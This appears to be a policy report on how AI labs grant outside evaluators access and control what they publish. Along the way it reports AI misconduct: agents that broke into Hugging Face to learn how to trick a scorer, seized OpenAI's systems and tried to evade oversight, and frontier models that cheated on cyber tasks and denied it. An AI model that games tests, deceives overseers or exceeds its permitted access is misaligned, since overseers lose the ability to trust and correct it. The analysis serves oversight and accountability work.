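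METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Readers can't see a change of emphasis and allow for it, as they can with a redaction.

### METR's statement about its own drafting

METR explained in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that it does not want to discourage them from sharing information about incidents. The investigators knew that their report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders after the next serious incident. METR wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

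This is the clearest evidence so far that evaluators soften their reports to protect access, which outsiders have long suspected but evaluators rarely admit. METR also worried about whether any developer would bring in outside investigators, not just about its own relationship with OpenAI.

METR did not list the judgment calls, so it is unclear how much the concern changed the report. If METR accepted thirty excerpts when it had wanted a hundred, most readers would lose little, particularly if it paraphrased others. They would lose more if it moved an unflattering finding from the summary to page 60, since few people read a 91-page report to the end. METR could show how much changed by publishing its private drafts, but OpenAI's right to redact presumably covers those too. The limit on excerpts also shows how much a lab's terms can limit the openness that Cotra has called for.

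The footnote is better evidence of METR's views than of labs' behavior. It shows that people with long experience negotiating access find the deterrence claim plausible enough to act on. Their opinion deserves some weight, since they see refusals and hard bargaining that outsiders don't. But they also have a reason to err on the side of caution. They would know if a blunt report lost them access, but if they softened a report, they might never find out that a harsher one would have been fine.

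### The dispute over independence

Critics soon argued against calling the investigation independent. OpenAI had chosen the period, limited the questions, controlled the data and kept the right to redact. If it disliked the result, it could withhold free credits, restrict METR's future access or exclude outsiders from the next investigation. One critic thought no other industry would accept such an arrangement as independent, and wanted neutral investigators with powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. This critic said the law should compel companies that would not agree. Another complained that the team was far too small, and that the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems deserved an investigation at least as much as the attack on Hugging Face.

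On this view, OpenAI got the credit for an outside investigation without much of the scrutiny. Critics directed most of their anger at the company, and even the critic who rejected the word "independent" thought the investigators had done well with what they were given.

METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had given outsiders access during its own investigation, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and made busy staff available. Otherwise, there would probably have been only the company's account. METR's praise should be discounted somewhat, since METR admitted it was trying to give developers reasons to do this again.

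The findings themselves are a better argument for METR's position, because OpenAI allowed them to be published even though little in them was flattering to the company. Press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers within hours of making contact with one another, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automated scorer. METR and Redwood also published findings about the agents' attempts to get around oversight.

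The critics are right that OpenAI held nearly all the power, but they overstate how much this affected the text. The limits on scope mattered more than the redactions. METR could mark a deleted passage and explain how much it mattered, but it had no evidence on the questions it had agreed not to ask, including whether the safeguards had failed and whether the repairs would work. Those are the questions an outside investigation could most usefully have answered.

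OpenAI's reasons for the limits may have had little to do with its reputation. One participant in the debate suspected that the company was mostly protecting research secrets about the unreleased model. The redactions fit this explanation, because they concerned how the model was built and how it reasoned, and METR attributed them to intellectual property. The limits on scope fit it less well, because OpenAI could have let someone check whether its alarms had gone off without revealing how it built the model.

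### How the press covered the reports

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as METR's. Forlini, writing in Fortune, took the most damaging facts from OpenAI's document. The company had taken a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its monitoring had failed to alert the staff running the test, and the company conceded that early signals could have led to a faster response. Forlini took the numbers of agents and messages and the new explanation of the motive from METR and Redwood.

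She mostly criticized OpenAI for what its report left out. The report did not include the instructions OpenAI had given the agents, or the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August. It was also less technical than the report Hugging Face had released in July. This pressure was different from the kind in the deterrence claim, because OpenAI was going to get bad press whatever it did, and it got some of it for saying too little.

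### Altman's promise

On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was responding to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had asked labs to let outside teams verify their safety work from inside their offices. Anthropic's version included desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish. Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI would do the same and share more soon.

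Whether OpenAI broke its word, as critics later complained, depends on how much of Anthropic's offer "the same" covered. Altman seems to have endorsed that offer rather than set out his own terms. He made the promise in a week when he was also calling for companies to cooperate. In an interview described in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026), he said the industry needed to put egos and competition aside and suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon.

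Within a week of the two labs' promises, outsiders sought firmer commitments in a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set out conditions the labs should meet, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

OpenAI's next announcement, on September 22, was broader but vaguer than Altman's promise. Outside groups would be able to assess models during training, not only before launch. But OpenAI named no partner, set no terms, and said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). It was in talks with METR and Redwood, among others, so their August report had not deterred OpenAI. In principles published the same day, OpenAI said that labs should have time to fix problems before assessors publish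 them and should be able to request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

### Three dismissals

At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

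OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later described a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

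The three researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in person but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told she had been dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter published on October 8, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, the subject of a September 1 article in The Information.

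OpenAI's account and Korbak's could both be accurate. A manager might think Korbak mishandled information by doing what he considered his job, and outsiders can't judge who was right without knowing what he told METR. Wang's case, as she describes it, had no direct connection with METR.

Even so, the dismissals may affect evaluators. Evaluators working inside a lab depend on staff to tell them which records exist and which results look odd. If employees believe that a careless conversation with METR could get them fired, they will say less, and the evaluator's access will shrink even if its contract doesn't change. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. The dismissals would then deter the lab's own staff from helping evaluators, an effect that the usual measures of access, such as days of testing or items shared, would not capture.

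It is less clear whether publicity played a part. METR's report appeared five weeks before news of the dismissals broke, and the article on Astra appeared four weeks before. A company that suspects leaks will watch more closely what its staff tell outsiders, including those it has invited, but OpenAI has not said that this happened.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. METR published its test of OpenAI's internal monitoring later in October, and a month after that it agreed to do more work with the company.

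### The November pilots

OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo would send six people for four months to look for signs that models were working against the people who oversee them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, would mainly help OpenAI's researchers.

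METR's access had widened since August, when it was not allowed to ask how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. It would now look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. For this it would have versions of the model saved during the run and records from the monitoring systems. Mowshowitz adds that METR would be able to set its own priorities within the agreed limits. METR and OpenAI also had a preliminary agreement on a further test of the monitoring.

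Many safety researchers compared the pilots with Altman's promise and were disappointed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She noted that real employees don't need their colleagues to be approved before discussing work with them. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

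The restrictions on conversations resemble what the dismissed researchers had feared. They could result from the same dispute, or from ordinary caution about secrets once outsiders are inside the company. OpenAI did agree to let Apollo publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that agreement an essential part of the pilot.

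### Publicity, control and outside pressure

The simplest reading of these five months is that publicity widened METR's access to OpenAI. In June, METR tested a finished model and received answers to a questionnaire. By August it was reading an unreleased model's raw reasoning on OpenAI's premises, and by November it had an agreement to study a training run. Bad press did not stop this, but most of it was about the attack, not anything METR had revealed. Better evidence that publicity did not deter OpenAI is that the company kept working with METR after August 26, although METR had written its report with continued cooperation in mind.

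Publicity may explain OpenAI's decision to invite outsiders better than severity does. As far as is publicly known, the message boards in May did not lead OpenAI to call in outsiders. OpenAI also did not let METR investigate the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, which was a serious event. It invited outsiders to examine the part of the incident in which another company was the victim and had already disclosed it publicly. A serious incident that stays inside a lab may not be enough to make the lab grant outside access. The comparison is loose because OpenAI may not have understood the early message boards, and an investigation of its own systems would have exposed more of its security arrangements.

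A more sceptical reading is that OpenAI gave more access while tightening its control over information. The limits on scope, the cap on excerpts, the dismissals and the rules about talking to staff all support this reading. But whether control tightened depends on the starting point. OpenAI already had a say over METR's post in June, when METR had nothing like nine in-depth conversations with researchers to regulate. New kinds of access were bound to bring some new rules. Publication terms improved in one respect, because METR and Apollo both secured the right to tell readers about the conditions they worked under. The sceptical reading fits September to November better, because Altman promised something close to employee status and OpenAI delivered much less two months later.

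Outside pressure best explains the timing of that promise. Altman made it within about a day of Amodei's essay and more than two weeks after METR's report. When OpenAI announced the pilots, it tied them to commitments under a White House accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention Altman's promise. Rivalry cannot explain the July invitation to METR, because Anthropic had not yet made its pledge, but the attack and the attention it drew are enough to explain it.

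These pressures depended partly on publicity. A rival's pledge puts pressure on a lab only if people hear about it, and governments took more interest in outside testing after a break-in that had been in the news for weeks. NPR describes Altman's promise as coming after details of the attack had alarmed the AI field and the public. Publicity about the incident probably helped widen access, mainly because being seen to refuse would have hurt OpenAI.

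As with the earlier cases, it remains unclear how OpenAI would treat an evaluator that published against its wishes. The pilots may provide a better test. Apollo's four months end around March 2027, and it plans to publish two reports. If either is harsh, OpenAI will have to decide whether to invite Apollo back, possibly with no recent scandal to make a refusal awkward.

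## What the 2026 agreements let evaluators publish

How much the public would learn from a harsh report depends on the evaluator's contract with the lab. In June 2026 OpenAI could legally stop METR from publishing some of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. By November evaluators at both OpenAI and Anthropic were freer to publish unfavourable conclusions, but the labs could still remove much of the evidence. Under one agreement, the evaluator could publish nothing about some models.

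### The agreement behind the GPT-5.6 Sol report

METR tested Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR explained in a footnote that it was legally free to publish anything that depended only on public information, but that OpenAI had the right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. This right came close to a veto, because an evaluator's main advantage over other outsiders is that it sees the unreleased model, the raw reasoning and the lab's account of its own incidents.

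OpenAI doesn't seem to have used it that way. OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and leave METR's safety conclusions alone, and METR reported that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. Two months later, METR wrote about the Hugging Face attack under terms that gave OpenAI only a right to redact, but METR changed the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. A contract's wording is therefore a poor guide to how much a lab influences a report.

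Still, an informal understanding is least dependable when an evaluator's findings are most serious. If METR had concluded that Sol was too dangerous to release, OpenAI could have fallen back on the written terms. METR recognised this and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, but it supported the arrangement because it wanted to try out methods of outside testing without the friction of a formal role.

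The four labs in METR's earlier pilot on internal AI agents had narrower control over publication. METR wrote a private report for each lab, the lab approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Because the labs were approving the release of particular facts, they had less say over the conclusions METR drew.

### Anthropic's October agreement with METR

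On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a six-person METR team employee-like access. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic had no veto over the risk analyses the team published.

Anthropic kept the right to require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) likewise describes METR as free to publish its conclusions, except for sensitive information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, as details of computing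 power and training are. The agreement appears to limit redactions to categories fixed in advance and to leave METR free to say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Limiting what a lab can remove to fixed categories of information helps evaluators, because the lab has to argue that a passage belongs in one of them and can't remove it just for being embarrassing. But these limits protect an evaluator's conclusions better than the evidence for them. The statement "This model deceives its overseers" reveals nothing about training, but an explanation of why the model does so might reveal a great deal, and a lab could remove most of that explanation under a category as broad as training information.

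METR has not always assessed whether labs' redactions were justified. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it saw the text both with and without redactions, and found the redactions justified on balance. In spring 2026 it drew on some non-public evidence from earlier collaborations to review another Anthropic report, but did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave that evidence out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Evaluators may lack the time or inclination to use a right to call redactions unjustified, which limits the right's value.

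The spring review is also evidence about whether publicity deters labs from granting access. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Part of the argument relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published these criticisms in May. By August its staff were working at Anthropic with far more access, and the October announcement followed.

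This case is stronger evidence than most because METR had criticised Anthropic's own reasoning, not just a model's behaviour. But a technical review of a staff survey was unlikely to attract much press, so the case shows more about whether Anthropic tolerates criticism than whether it tolerates publicity. METR also published two versions of the review, one of Anthropic's report as first received and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections. An appendix on the differences let readers see what had changed, which they could not do with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

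None of these terms would help METR if Anthropic ended the arrangement. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at will. Gyges also thought that METR's social ties to AI companies would disqualify many of its staff under the independence rules for accountants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The October terms, which became public after Gyges wrote, address part of this complaint because they give Anthropic no veto. METR could publish what it had already found, but it would still depend on Anthropic to find anything more.

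### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

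METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also included a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

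METR probably did not do this work under the October terms. The work began a month before Amodei's pledge, and its terms allowed redaction of anything non-public, which is much broader than redaction of certain sensitive findings. But the work continued for two weeks after the announcement, and METR linked its right to disclose redactions to a policy it had published on October 14. The two sides may therefore have changed the terms partway through. If the October terms did apply, they are much weaker than the press coverage suggested.

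Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible, since rivals would want to know what makes Anthropic's research faster. But the redacted evidence would also have helped readers judge whether Anthropic had been frank about the speed-up. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to conclude from it, which gives readers particular reason to want the underlying data.

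METR was able to publish a criticism on this point. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a less certain estimate. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but still considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by mid-July.

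Anthropic let METR tell the public that its August report had understated its private doubts. Anthropic could have removed the private report's figures by arguing that they were non-public information. Bot Mutiny put the redactions in its headline alongside the main estimate, and Brinsa considered the gap between the private and public versions a bigger story than the acceleration. Both are small outlets, so the coverage probably did Anthropic little harm.

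### Why evaluators want to describe what they cannot say

That coverage was possible only because METR was allowed to tell readers about the redactions. Apollo calls this kind of permission "meta-transparency". It addresses a problem Ronald Dye described, in which outsiders don't know whether there is anything to hide.

Suppose evaluators publish 100 reports. The lab has removed evidence of a serious fault from 10 of them, only harmless trade secrets from 30, and nothing from the other 60. If evaluators cannot mention redactions, all 100 reports look alike, and each has a 10% chance of concealing a serious fault. If evaluators can say when a report has been redacted, readers can trust the 60 complete reports and know that each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of concealing a serious fault.

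Now suppose that evaluators can also say whether the missing material affected their conclusions, and that it did in all 10 of the bad cases and 5 of the harmless ones. Readers can then rule out a hidden fault in 25 of the 40 redacted reports, while the chance of one in the remaining 15 rises to 67%. This gives a lab with nothing to hide a reason to redact as little as possible, to stay out of that group.

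Such notices cannot replace the evidence. Cotra argues that outsiders cannot simply verify labs' claims about losing control of AI, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. An evaluator's verdict on such a question depends heavily on judgement, so readers who know that evidence is missing still can't tell whether they would have agreed with the verdict. METR also found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

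The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to make these notices routine through AEF-1, its standard on minimum operating conditions for evaluations. Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI.

A shared standard helps evaluators in negotiations because they can ask every lab for the same permission to list the restrictions it imposes. Without one, an evaluator who asks a lab for this permission may seem to be planning a complaint. If evaluators use the standard consistently, readers will also notice when an item is missing. The disclosures don't oblige a lab to release any evidence, so their effect depends on whether readers and reporters penalise labs for what they withhold.

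### OpenAI's principles and the November pilots

In September, OpenAI had set out its own position on publication in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. The document covers four areas to assess and seven principles for assessing them. One area is "safety cases", structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity. Constantin reports that assessors would examine whether the evidence for a case is sound and whether staff followed its conditions.

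The principles give labs time to fix problems before publication, which makes most sense when the fault is in a model or a safeguard. If an assessor finds that OpenAI staff ignored the conditions of a safety case for a month, the company can prevent a repeat but cannot undo what happened, so a delay mainly gives it time to prepare its response.

OpenAI's November pilots wrote these principles into contracts. Apollo secured the clearest limit on redactions. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Its two reports will also list questions it could not assess.

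The rule about what employees tell Apollo is stricter. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is defensible because one employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a company's formal attestation is better evidence than a remark in conversation. But to ask for the attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard. If only a few people could have known it, managers may guess who talked, and after the October dismissals some staff may keep quiet.

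Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to OpenAI's requests to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. It can tell the public if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined, but it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce will test at least one of them.

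That is a serious restriction. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise before a model is released. An evaluator bound by Transluce's terms could have published very little about the Hugging Face attack, because most of the activity came from an internal research model.

Transluce can raise disagreements about access or redactions with OpenAI's executives and with the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, it can approach the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings, including those about internal-only models, so people with some authority over the company will see findings that the public cannot. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and outsiders would have difficulty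 telling whether it had acted on a warning.

OpenAI's protocols for the pilots also included "responsible disclosure periods", which are embargoes of a kind borrowed from software security. Their effect depends on how long they last and when they begin. A lab could delay publication by commenting slowly on the draft if the period begins with the finished report, but not if it begins when the evaluator first reports a fault. Unless the embargo ends by the time the model goes on sale, people could be using a model with a fault that the evaluator is forbidden to mention.

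Publication is less important in Goodfire's pilot, which mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot looks much like contract work. Because METR can set its own priorities, it should be harder for OpenAI to keep an awkward question out of the report by preventing METR from investigating it.

### The critics' objections

Better publication terms are of limited use if the evaluator has seen too little. Apollo had planned to examine training, testing and internal use, but by early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Researchers at Nightingale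 warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Transluce also told readers its access was not comparable to an employee's.

Von Arx raised the other main objection, that evaluators had too little contact with staff. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. That answer has some merit, but AEF-1 already covers what evaluators should disclose about their conditions.

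OpenAI's reply on scope is harder to assess. OpenAI said it was giving Apollo models, training records, monitoring information and help from staff, but it had divided the assessment into two stages and described the access only for the first. Meinke's complaint may therefore concern limits that OpenAI intends to relax in the second stage. If OpenAI doesn't relax them, Apollo could publish everything it found and still tell the public little about internal use.

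Apollo's complaint shows the meta-transparency clause working. Apollo publicly criticised its host less than three weeks after the pilots were announced, while Apollo's staff still had months of work to do there. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, it might have had to wait or say nothing.

### One finding under five agreements

A hypothetical finding can show how the agreements differ. Suppose an evaluator concludes from training-run transcripts that an unreleased model hides its mistakes from the people supervising it. An engineer also mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for nine days. The evaluator finishes its report on April 1, and the lab plans to release the model on June 1. Assume that OpenAI's disclosure period in the pilots lasts 30 days after the report is finished, and that the other agreements involve no delay beyond the lab's review.

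| Agreement | What the public learns | When |
|---|---|---|
| METR and OpenAI, June | The conclusion, if OpenAI keeps to the informal understanding. Otherwise nothing, unless METR can repeat the result on the public model | April with OpenAI's approval, otherwise after June 1 |
| METR and Anthropic, terms of the November assessment | Probably the conclusion, with a notice that Anthropic removed evidence that METR relied on | April |
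| METR and Anthropic, October | The conclusion, any evidence that is not sensitive, and METR's opinion of the redactions | April |
| Apollo and OpenAI, November | The conclusion and an account of what is missing. The engineer's remark appears only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it | May 1 |
| Transluce and OpenAI, November | Nothing about this model while it remains internal. The Safety and Security Committee receives the full findings | June 1 at the earliest |

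A lab could block publication of the transcripts under any of the agreements, because they come from a training run and it can reasonably call them confidential. The nine days without monitoring reveal little that a rival could use, but they are the most embarrassing part of the finding. Under the June agreement, OpenAI could have blocked their disclosure as non-public information. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI would have to either attest to the gap or let Apollo tell readers that it had declined. Apollo might also find the gap in the monitoring records, and then it would not need the engineer's account.

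If Transluce finds that a model hides its mistakes and OpenAI shelves the model for that reason, Transluce can never publish the finding under its terms, because the model stays internal. In 2025, Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, which also went unreleased. The public learned of this advice because Anthropic chose to publish it. Under terms like Transluce's, Apollo could not have published it itself.

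### What the terms suggest about labs' fears

On paper, labs have given up much of their control over evaluators' conclusions but kept a good deal of control over evidence. This suggests that they worry more about secrets than about embarrassment, since labs that mainly feared bad publicity would probably have fought hardest to control the conclusions. But removing evidence also reduces embarrassment, which weakens the inference. GPT-4's lie to a freelance worker made news around the world because it was a vivid story, and a bare statement that the model sometimes deceived people would have received less coverage.

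In the invented example from the start of the report, a lab faced a 30% chance of losing $30 million through publicity, which made access worth −$3 million. Suppose the conclusion alone accounts for $10 million of that loss and the vivid details for the other $20 million. If the lab can remove the details, its expected loss falls from $9 million to $3 million, and access becomes worth $3 million.

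A notice that the lab has removed evidence reduces this advantage. If the notice causes $5 million of bad press whenever a finding appears, access is worth $1.5 million. If it also makes outsiders trust the evaluation less, so that the benefit of testing falls from $10 million to $8 million, access is worth −$0.5 million and the lab again refuses to grant it. A redaction right can therefore make a nervous lab more willing to admit evaluators, but a lab that uses it heavily may lose most of what it hoped to gain from testing.

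## Government testers in Britain, the United States and the European Union

Governments also test unreleased models. In Britain and the United States, they need the labs' consent, just as private evaluators do. But a government can offer help that METR cannot, such as expertise from its intelligence agencies, and it may withhold a result for reasons unrelated to the lab's reputation.

### How the British institute gets models and when it names them

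The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, cannot compel a company to share a model. It relies on the labs' goodwill, and changing that would take legislation, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). In return, the institute's testers tell labs about safety gaps so that the labs can fix them, and they have found major gaps in every leading model they have tried, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026).

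According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a good test requires a version of the model without safeguards, the ability to train it further, and regular discussions with the lab's own testers. The institute gives each main AI company and each pre-deployment test its own code name, and it shares details only with named staff.

Its publication policy dates from February 2024. The AI Safety Institute (2024) said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the tests. Within those limits, its practice on naming models has varied:

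| Published | Subject | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several models already open to the public | No |
| November and December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, tested before release with the institute's American counterpart | Yes |
| December 2025 | Changes in safeguards from one generation of models to the next | No |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattacks | Yes |
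| October 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download | Yes |

The need for a lab's permission doesn't explain this pattern. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* describes the models in the May 2024 exercise as publicly available, yet the results refer only to "several LLMs". The institute did name Mythos, which Anthropic had declined to release to the public.

The type of result may matter more. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described Mythos as a step up over earlier models, which supported Anthropic's stated reason for holding it back. Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version, but the first report had hardly embarrassed the company, so this reveals little about how well it tolerates bad news. The December 2025 results were about safeguards, and the UK government presented them by model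 generation. Testers had needed minutes to find a general way past one model's safety rules and several hours for a later one.

There are exceptions. The 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet included poor results for its safeguards. In May 2026 the institute's testers told the New York Times that they had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. For the same article, the newspaper, citing safety, agreed to withhold the name of another system that had given the testers dangerous biological information.

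In January 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan, asked which labs had given the institute early access, refused to give "a running commentary" because of "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The security reason is sound while a fault remains unfixed, because naming the lab would show attackers where to look, but it is weaker once the lab has fixed the fault. The commercial sensitivities could be a product's secrets, a company's embarrassment or both. Neither reason justifies refusing to confirm, months after a launch, that the institute tested a model.

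### What readers lose without names

Suppose the institute tests five chatbots and gets dangerous instructions from one in ten minutes, but needs ten hours for each of the others. If it publishes only the range, a hospital choosing among the five at random has a 20% chance of picking the weak one. If it also published the names, the hospital could avoid that chatbot. Without names, the four careful labs get no credit for their work and share the blame with the careless one. In the earlier inequality, leaving out names reduces L for a lab that fails, but also reduces B for a lab that passes.

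In work from July 2026, the institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Because the labs shared the embarrassment, none had much reason to regret taking part.

Labs can fill the gap by reporting the institute's results themselves, but Google has done so only in part. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) summarises outside testers' findings without naming the testers. One evaluation rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels. Readers cannot tell who made that judgement or match it to a British publication that omits model names. The testers had also worked on an earlier version, which Google considered similar to the one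 it released.

Officials see more than the public does. The UK government says the institute shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. Its public silence is therefore less harmful than a private evaluator's would be, because someone in government can prepare for a danger. But the institute is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for release decisions, so a lab risks little by ignoring a warning that isn't made public.

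### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 without a safety report. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, it had promised to publish its risk assessments and to explain whether outsiders, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing. Fortune (2025) accused the company on April 9 of breaking its promises, including one it had made at the White House in 2023. Google's head of product for Gemini had said the release was "experimental", although the company had already offered the model to all free users.

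A short document followed 22 days after the release, and a fuller one on April 28 mentioned outside testers but did not name them. The British government did not press the matter in public. In July the minister Feryal Clark said only that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the institute was in discussions with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

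Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of a breach of trust in an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI published on August 29. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name its testers and give the exact dates of their work. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Google replied that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI". Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the model was public, though most readers would have taken its reply to mean checks before release.

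Google did better with its next flagship, Gemini 3. In November, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) wrote in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that the British institute had received early access. They also named three private testers, including Apollo, but gave no testing dates. In December, Google and the institute signed a research agreement that provides for shared data and joint publications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

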